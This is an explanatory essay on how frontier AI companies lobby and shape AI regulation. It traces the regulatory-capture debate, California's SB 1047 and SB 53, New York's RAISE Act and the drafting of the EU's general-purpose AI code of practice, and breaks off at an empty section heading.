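# How frontier AI developers influence AI policy, and the case for debating their positions in public

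## What counts as influence, and when it becomes capture

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and reason across a wide range of subjects. Legislatures, regulators and international bodies have been writing rules for these models for the past several years, and the companies have taken part. A developer's policy position is what it asks of lawmakers or regulators, whether in a published letter or at a private dinner.

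The most familiar way to press such a position is lobbying, which means communicating with officials to influence their decisions. The United States and the European Union keep public records of some lobbying, but much contact falls outside them. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) treats private meetings beyond the regulated channels as a separate practice. Consultations are more open, because a public body invites written views on a rule or plan and anyone may reply. Evidence also reaches regulators through these comments, which is the subject of *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). Developers also sit on government advisory boards, propose text for bills and codes, sign pledges at international summits, and send staff to the standards bodies that write detailed technical specifications. Their executives and investors give money to election campaigns,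 some of it through super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Another dispute in the United States is over which level of government should make the rules. Preemption, in which a federal law or measure overrides state laws on the same matter, can replace fifty sets of rules with one good one, or it can remove state protections and put little in their place. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives an example of the second outcome from finance. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the national banks and savings institutions they supervised.

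### Why governments need the companies

Officials cannot write workable rules for AI models without knowing how companies build them, what tests can detect and what a given requirement would cost. The companies hold most of that knowledge. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of industry influence in the United States, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) accept that this makes some industry participation both inevitable and desirable.

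The same need gives the companies power. Wei and colleagues interviewed a former congressional staffer who recalled a hearing with witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials. The witnesses mixed helpful information about cybercrime with material that suited the company. The staffer also compared arguing with an AI company about technical matters to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military knows the numbers better and can always produce more. Companies can also withhold information. Another interviewee pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

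Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, with industry employing 85 percent of the 2023 total. The idea of capture concerns a separate question, whether this lobbying led to bad policy.

### A two-part test

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. A company that lobbies hard for a rule that benefits the public is therefore exercising influence without capture. The definition also excludes bad laws that a legislature passes through its own confusion, with no company involved.

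The first half is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest in AI is. When Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what regulation should achieve, they collected 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, and the next most common goal, beneficial use, came up in seven.

An older, narrower model still shapes much of the debate. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it to their own benefit. He reasoned that an industry with political power asks for rules rather than cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it, whereas control over entry keeps them out. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, he noted, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Railroads used state limits on truck weight against a new competitor. Texas and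 Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but readers have associated it with him ever since.

Applied to AI, Stigler's model predicts that the largest developers will seek strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, such as requirements for licences and expensive tests. The definition in Wei and colleagues also covers the opposite case, in which companies weaken or prevent a rule. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and think it describes most of the alarm about capture in recent decades better than Stigler's model does.

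Capture can make the same bill too strict or too weak. Suppose a state plans to make developers test each new model for dangerous abilities, and a sound test costs $2 million. If a large developer persuades legislators to require a $50 million certification that finds nothing more than the $2 million test would, two start-ups might close as a result. If it instead persuades them to accept a one-page statement that the company writes about itself, a dangerous model might go on sale. Both laws are captured. But suppose legislators choose the $2 million test after hearing from hospitals and universities, and the developer already runs that test. This law is not captured, even though it is exactly what the developer wanted, because the developer did not cause the result and the public lost nothing.

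Carpenter and Moss build their standard of proof around this last possibility. Someone who alleges capture should first set out an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to show it is wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, that the industry intended the shift, and that it acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Evidence that a company gained or had a motive is not enough. Requiring intent goes further than Wei and colleagues' definition, and Carpenter and Moss admit that it may lead them to miss real cases, but they think it is far more common to find capture where there is none.

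In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission would satisfy the public's wish for supervision, while the supervision itself stayed almost entirely nominal. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof that railroads captured the first national regulators. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one interested observer expected. Showing that the commission went on to favour the railroads requires evidence of what it did. The same caution applies to any leaked memo or draft from an AI company, however frank.

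A rule can favour large firms and still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays the economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug approval. Proving that a medicine is safe and effective is expensive, and established companies bear the cost more easily than small innovators. This harms competition, but it amounts to capture only if companies skewed the rule in their favour and left the public worse off as a result. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, where industry has reduced the value of a regulation but the public is still better off than with none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced entirely.

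### What experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank staff and grantmakers, most of them in the United States and a few in Europe. The researchers did not contact anyone then working at a company developing general-purpose models, so the results describe how outsiders saw the companies.

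The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways industry can exert influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time. Agenda-setting, which means deciding which problems officials discuss and in what terms, came up in 15 interviews. For example, a company might argue that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China, or publish a voluntary safety policy that lawmakers then take as their starting point. Advocacy, which covers meetings, events and other direct persuasion, came up in 13 interviews. Academic capture, in which company money, computing power or jobs steer the research that policymakers later rely on, came up in 10. Information management, the selective release or withholding of facts, came up in 9.

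Most of the experts worried about rules that were too weak, or about having no rules at all. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to hold back competitors, and two of them dismissed it. One, an economist, saw no point in regulatory barriers to entry in a business of "billion-dollar training runs". The other thought developers had no reason to build such barriers because their products were not yet a commercial success. That second reason is weaker now. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, describes a later market in which quality-adjusted prices for AI models had fallen by about 80 percent since 2023 and newcomers were matching the leaders. Companies in that position have a motive to keep rivals out, but the motive alone doesn't show that they are using policy to do so.

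Campaign money has also become more important. In early 2024, four experts named donations and gifts as an important channel of influence. By 2025, Birhane and colleagues record, technology investors and executives were pledging tens of millions of dollars to a super PAC effort supporting industry-friendly policies.

Despite their concern, most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding from the study that it had. They did not choose their sample at random, and they asked only about harmful influence, so the interviews do not measure how much of the companies' advice was useful. No general-purpose AI rules were yet in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union, so enforcement was almost untested. The study is best read as a baseline of what informed people outside the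 companies had noticed before the main laws took effect.

Wei and colleagues report, based on press investigations, that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If that is right, anyone who relies only on a developer's published statements will tend to overestimate the company's support for regulation.

### What a count of news reports can show

Two years later, in May 2026, Birhane and colleagues published an attempt to count the practices. They sorted them into 27 mechanisms under five headings:

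- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political contributions;
- conflicting involvement, which includes the "revolving door" between public office and company jobs;
- market influence, for instance when a group of companies sets standards without other interested parties;
- elusion of law, from disregarding a statute to retaliating against whistleblowers;
- epistemic and discourse influence, a broad class that takes in sponsored research, publicity campaigns and exaggerated accounts of what AI can do.

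They then read 100 news articles and marked 249 instances of the mechanisms. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had built in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They studied "Big AI", which includes companies such as Apple and the chipmaker Nvidia as well as the frontier developers.

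About half of the articles also contained an argument that, in the researchers' view, served to justify capture. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 percent of all the articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15 percent. Appeals to the national interest came next, followed by competitiveness at 12 percent. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the strongest form of the national-interest argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the claim that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Companies and governments both make this claim, and the paper contends that it fails on national-security grounds as well.

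These numbers show which tactics and arguments reached the news and which appeared together. Complaints about red tape, for example, appeared alongside lobbying in six articles and alongside private meetings in six. The numbers don't measure how common a tactic is. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' forum and 3 percent of the Reuters stories, most likely because routine lobbying seldom makes a wire story, while researchers interested in capture look for it. Both sets also leave out anything that nobody reported.

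The coding also involved a good deal of judgement. Two people read each article separately. They chose identical mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and left out any mechanism they could not agree on.

A more basic limit is that the form the researchers filled in for each article recorded conduct but had no field for whether a policy changed, or whether the change hurt the public. An "instance" in their data therefore need not be capture under the two-part test. Some of the conduct, such as breaching copyright law, requires no contact with a policymaker. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they do not try to measure how far capture occurs, and they draw no causal link between the mechanisms and regulatory outcomes. Yet they also urge policymakers in the paper to treat the industry's power as an emergency, and they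 write in a public summary of its "control of narrative and regulation". They may be right, but the 249 instances do not establish it. The taxonomy, used as a checklist of practices to look for in a particular case, is more useful than the totals.

### Safety as an argument against oversight

Some influence is hard to spot because it takes the form of a safety measure. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) uses a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu made in 2003 when writing about file-sharing networks and copyright. A company can use technology to avoid an existing law, or it can try to influence future law. Wu was thinking mainly of lobbying as the way to influence future law, but Yew and Judge argue that companies now use technical practices to do this too.

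Yew and Judge give encryption as one example of avoidance. A messaging company that cannot read its users' messages protects their privacy and also escapes the burden of answering official demands for the contents. Model evaluations, the tests developers run for dangerous abilities, are an example of change. Yew and Judge argue that by presenting the science of testing as rigorous but young, companies make themselves the technical authority and steer governments toward voluntary commitments.

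In its 2024 response to a California safety bill, Anthropic cited the "nascency" of evaluation science as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. In 2023, OpenAI had told a US consultation that government should focus on maturing the same field. Google, in its response to the EU on the draft AI Act, asked for privacy-enhancing technologies to be prioritized, and added that this would make it difficult to show compliance with the draft's rules on datasets or to give authorities direct access to the data.

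Each of those statements could be true. The science of evaluation was young in 2023 and 2024, and Yew and Judge do not argue that the techniques fail to protect people. They show that a sincere technical point can also serve a commercial interest, so officials have to judge the point on its merits. One way to check such a point is to follow it over time. A developer that opposes binding tests because the science is immature should say what would count as mature, and drop the objection once the science meets that standard.

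### Accusations of capture

The charge of capture can itself be a form of lobbying. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of the companies and investors who make it, such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, because they tend to direct it at rules they would rather not have. They also cite research on how talk of captured regulators helped legitimise the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire trade. Carpenter and Moss see the same habit in scholars such as Stigler and many of his followers, who moved quickly from finding that industry had captured a regulation to recommending that government abolish it.

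Versions of this argument are now common in AI policy. The R Street Institute relies on the theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", named after the bootleggers who profited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales and the Baptists who supported the bans on principle. The institute compares sincere AI safety advocates to the Baptists, because their warnings give moral cover to large developers that want costly rules for their rivals. It concludes that private governance, through bodies such as insurers and voluntary standards groups, may be preferable to legislation. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, similarly argues that regulators who lack expertise will turn to the industry for guidance, and that large technology companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson concludes that legislators should pass fewer laws aimed at particular technologies and leave more to the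 courts.

The mechanism is plausible, and anyone who favours strict rules should take it seriously. But the R Street Institute describes a motive and an opportunity without naming an AI law that incumbents obtained this way, and the experts in Wei and colleagues' interviews mostly feared pressure in the other direction. Private governance would not obviously avoid the problem, since companies can also capture auditors and standards bodies. Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree, and a partly captured rule may still serve the public better than no rule, so anyone who wants to abolish such a rule has to compare the two.

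Before calling a particular law, code or pledge a case of capture, it makes sense to ask some plainer questions. What did the developers ask for, in private as well as in public? How much of that did lawmakers or regulators grant in the final text? How much of this could legislators, the press and the public see while there was still time to object? And what did their scrutiny change? If a clause changes after outsiders read it and complain, and nothing else explains the change, that is some evidence that openness matters. That effect can't be assumed, since most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would do much to curb industry influence.

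## State safety laws in California and New York

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have made the developers of the largest AI models accountable to the state for preventing catastrophes. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), none of the dozens of AI bills in the legislature that year attracted more disdain from big technology companies, start-up founders and investors. Several of the companies put their objections in letters that are now public, so readers can compare what they asked for with what lawmakers wrote.

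The California Legislature's *SB 1047* covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described its requirements a year later, while reviewing the bill that replaced it. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write safety protocols, secure the model against intruders and build in a way to shut it down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and make reasonable efforts to prevent it. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. The text of SB 1047 also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

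If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could have owed a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a model with $100 million of computing costs, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat offence.

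### What the developers asked for

Meta objected early to the California bill in a June 2024 letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In it, Meta privacy executive Rob Sherman complained of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Meta lets anyone download and modify its Llama models, and it argued that developers would stop releasing models this way if they could be held responsible for what others did with the code. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI.

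OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August and asked for no amendments. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters for federal agencies, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was close to right, because Kwon's complaint was about which government should regulate, which no amendment could have resolved.

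One developer's chief executive took the other side. Elon Musk of xAI posted in August that California should probably pass the bill.

Anthropic's requests were the most detailed. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) opposed the bill as it stood. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all of its proposed changes, but made no promise if they made only some. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a company over its precautions before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so a state agency could easily prescribe the wrong ones. It said that its own safety policy had taken months to write and that the first product launch under it had exposed many ambiguities.

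Anthropic proposed that companies publish a safety protocol but decide its contents themselves. Before any harm occurred, enforcement would concentrate on companies that failed to publish or carry out a protocol, or lied about it. The core of the proposal, according to Anthropic, was that a developer would share the liability for a catastrophe if its poor protocol had contributed to it.

On 15 August Wiener amended the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that he had dropped the perjury penalty and a planned agency, the Frontier Model Division, and had changed the legal standard for developers. Anthropic had asked for the first two changes in its letter. It had also objected to the old standard, "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, which Wiener replaced with "reasonable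 care". Wiener said that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. But he kept three provisions that Anthropic had wanted to remove or loosen: a duty on cloud companies to check who was buying large amounts of computing power, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and broad protection for whistleblowers.

Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI thought the amendments were more about optics than substance. He thought they might appease a couple of leading companies but did little for universities and open-source developers.

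### Anthropic's August letter

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the bill had improved "to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs". People often quote that phrase as an endorsement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, describes it as "cautious support" and leaves out the next sentence, which begins "However, we are not certain of this" and then mentions aspects that still seemed "concerning or ambiguous".

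In his letter to Newsom, Amodei placed the bill roughly halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version, set out its pros and cons, and described what a good framework would contain "regardless of whether or not SB 1047 is adopted". He never asked Newsom to sign it. The letter is compatible with either signing or vetoing the bill, because someone who thinks a bill is probably slightly better than nothing might reasonably sign it, or veto it and wait for a better one.

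### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August (Ghaffary, 2024). The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and allied groups then asked Newsom to veto it, objecting to "untenable liability risks" and to the checks on cloud customers, which they called "industry-killing". Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives had already written to him asking for a veto.

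Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He added that any framework had to be based on evidence and keep pace with the technology.

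The first of these reasons resembles the trade groups' argument that small companies can also build risky models, which they repeated in a 2025 letter and described as their consistent position since SB 1047. The resemblance does not show that they persuaded Newsom. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that he disagreed with those who saw no role for California in national security risks from AI. A year later he signed a law that again applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put its heaviest duties on the richest developers. If size thresholds had been his main objection, he would have had the same reason to veto the second bill.

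### From liability to transparency

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a working group on frontier models. Li, a former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that lawmakers consider wider protection for whistleblowers. It also stressed independent evaluation. It warned that companies may withhold what they know, citing the tobacco industry, which had concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

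Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around these recommendations. The bill requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and to follow it. It lists the topics the framework must cover but does not otherwise specify its contents, and it creates no new liability for a catastrophe. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed amendments that would have required annual outside audits from 2030. Legislators had removed the audit requirement by September.

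Anthropic supported SB 53 and told legislators that the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. Amodei had made a good argument against this kind of law in Anthropic's 2024 letter to Newsom. He warned that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval, and he asked for stronger incentives such as liability. SB 53 goes somewhat further than transparency because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but a company that writes a weak framework and follows it faces little risk of a penalty.

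In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or had a safety agreement with a relevant US federal agency. The final text of SB 53 meets part of this request. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if it is at least as strict as SB 53, but the bill has no matching provision for the European code. After the bill passed, Meta called it a step in the right direction, with areas for improvement.

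The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. They wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, more flexible deadlines and no special whistleblower rules for one industry. They also wanted the bill to cover risky models from small companies. Legislators met none of these demands in full. The bill that reached Newsom was still far less demanding than the one he had vetoed.

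| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on those earning over $500 million a year |
| Before release | Assess risks and take reasonable precautions; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
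| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Required | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on assessing or managing safety risks |
| Cloud companies | Must check large customers | No duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of computing costs, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

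For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual sales. That is unlikely to change a large developer's decisions, though a public finding that the developer had broken its own safety promises might.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53's duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

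Both parts have to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as if any one item would be enough. The September committee analysis at one point shortens the first part to "more than 50 deaths", which leaves out the injured.

The thresholds took about two years to settle. SB 1047 had used mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The July 2025 version of SB 53 raised the damage figure to $1 billion and set the casualty figure at 100 people. Its wording closely resembles that of a New York bill from the same year, though the committee credits SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the working group as the new bill's inspirations. Between July and September, legislators widened the definition by lowering the casualty figure to 50, a change missing from the committee's list of recent changes. Anthropic later reused the thresholds in a draft federal bill.

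Legislators narrowed the second part over the same weeks. In July it covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final version covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model step by step to write code that disables a bank's systems, and the attack destroys $2 billion worth of property. The July wording would have covered this attack, but the final wording probably would not, because the gang supervised it throughout.

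### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its Assembly sponsor was Alex Bores, whose later campaign for Congress drew heavy spending by an industry-backed super PAC. Like SB 53, the bill required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. But it gave them 72 hours to report, set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, and barred them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047 had contained a similar ban.

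Developers opposed the bill largely through associations. According to the Future of Life Institute, two trade groups warned that the bill could conflict with federal policy and asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it: Tech:NYC, which Meta co-founded, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which counts Meta among its members and has ties to Google. The AI Alliance, another group with links to Meta, wrote to state leaders objecting to the bill's scope. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, criticised the bill publicly.

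Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after the bill's sponsors agreed to rewrite much of it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and created a state office to oversee large developers. Trade groups had wanted a veto, and the law Hochul signed was weaker than the bill they had opposed. She and the sponsors negotiated the changes privately, so it is harder than in California to tell which company or association asked for what.

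New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the state has already opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026 and also due to take effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 that would have started in 2030. A developer that persuades one state to drop a requirement may still face it in another, which helps to explain why several companies have pressed for federal law to override state laws.

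### OpenAI's subpoenas

Encode, a youth-led nonprofit, co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. In October 2025 its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home that August with a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. It had issued the subpoena as part of Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop the company from changing its corporate structure. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics while the legislature was still debating SB 53.

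Tyler Johnston runs The Midas Project, a watchdog group that also supported SB 53. He said OpenAI had made a similar demand for the names of journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had talked to about the restructuring. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas.

Kwon replied publicly for OpenAI, pointing out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. He said the company had good reason to ask who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other rules.

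It was fair for OpenAI to ask about Musk's money, since he was suing the company. But that does not explain why it needed an advocate's correspondence with legislators about a state bill, which is what Calvin objected to most. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small nonprofit that has to hire lawyers over its messages to lawmakers may hesitate to send more.

### Tracing a request to a line of text

The amendments of August 2024 are among the easiest cases of this kind of influence to trace, because anyone could compare the three documents involved. Anthropic published an itemised list of requests, and three weeks later Wiener changed the bill and acknowledged the company's concerns. Anthropic then told the governor which requests Wiener had not met.

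Public criticism also changed SB 1047 in a way that no developer had asked for. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google called publicly for stronger whistleblower protection, shortly after Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. The Markup reports that legislators then expanded the bill's whistleblower protections. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that recommended this, said she had acted because insiders felt muzzled.

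It is harder to tell how much Anthropic influenced SB 53, the 2025 bill. The bill includes several provisions that Anthropic had sought unsuccessfully in July 2024. It allows 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, imposes no duties on cloud companies, and gives contractors no whistleblower protection. The match is striking, particularly the 15 days, but no legislator has publicly credited Anthropic with these provisions, and other companies may have wanted them too.

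The Assembly committee's September analysis lists more than a dozen changes that narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, legislators dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and let companies send summaries of the risks from models used in-house to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. The analysis doesn't specify whose concerns each change addressed. One change raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which moved the bill further from what the trade associations had asked for, since they objected to any threshold based on a company's size. Some other opponent may have wanted that change.

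Anthropic is the only frontier developer in the committee's list of registered positions on SB 53. Google, Meta and OpenAI are not listed, but associations that include some of them are. An association's letter gives its members' combined view without showing any disagreement between them. It also lets a company benefit from opposition without having to defend it in its own name.

Much of the bargaining also took place in private. In late August 2025, Wiener said he was negotiating with tech opponents before a crucial committee vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). The resulting text is dated 5 September, and the committee heard the bill on 11 September, a day before the session was due to end. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

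The removal of the audits comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture. The committee noted that the audits matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and it attributed their removal to the opposition. But there is no public account of who pressed for the change or why legislators agreed. There may have been a good reason, such as doubt that enough qualified auditors would exist by 2030, but nobody had to argue it in public.

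## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act sets binding but broadly worded duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. After lawmakers adopted it in 2024, thirteen independent experts wrote a code of practice that sets out how companies can show they comply. Developers lobbied over both documents, but their influence on the code is easier to trace because the experts published three drafts before the final text.

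### Lobbying over the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021. Its draft put the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, and lawmakers soon began discussing whether models with many possible uses should also count as high-risk. In September 2022 OpenAI argued against classifying these models as high-risk in a seven-page paper it sent to officials. The paper became public nine months later, when Perrigo (2023) reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, using records from freedom of information requests.

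OpenAI wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. The version of the AI Act the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left the amendment out. OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its comments. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to keep the heaviest duties off general-purpose systems, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI achieved by itself.

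The companies had far more contact with officials than their critics did. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. Meta sent member states a 134-page document that copied the negotiators' working table, with three columns for the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Meta put its own wording in the fourth column, where negotiators would record their agreement. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts from the duties of model providers.

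In November 2023 the talks nearly collapsed when Germany, France and Italy suddenly opposed binding rules for the models themselves. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed their opposition to pressure from national AI companies. Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reported that the three governments had proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper. Germany was backing a local developer, Aleph Alpha. France had Mistral, where lobbying was led by Cédric O, a co-founder who had been the country's digital economy minister until 2022. In *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, Meyer (2023) considered these ties the most likely explanation for the change. That may be right, but governments can also want a national AI industry without being lobbied by companies.

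The three governments got only part of what they wanted. Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties are legally binding, but the details are in a voluntary code.

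Andrews (2025) explained in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies that sign the code get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signing does not prove compliance, and companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate their compliance in another way. The code is meant to fill the gap until European standards bodies produce technical standards for general-purpose AI models.

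### How the drafting worked

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, chose the thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered the assessment of systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and governance inside companies. The Office said it had selected people without financial interests in the outcome.

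About 1,000 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and publishers joined the opening session in September 2024. They could comment in writing on each draft and attend working group meetings. Companies that provide models also had their own workshops with the chairs, the first of which took place before a draft existed.

| Stage | Open to all participants | For model providers only |
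|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft | Written consultation, 427 submissions | Workshop on 23 October 2024 |
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Comments until 28 November, 354 submissions; working groups | Workshops |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Comments until 15 January 2025, 336 submissions; working groups | Workshops in the week of 20 January |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Comments until 30 March; working groups | Workshops in the week of 24 March |

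The European Commission said in its notice of the October meeting, *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), that providers could "discuss directly with the Chairs". The workshops followed Chatham House rules, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Commission promised to give all participants minutes.

### The complaint about privileged access

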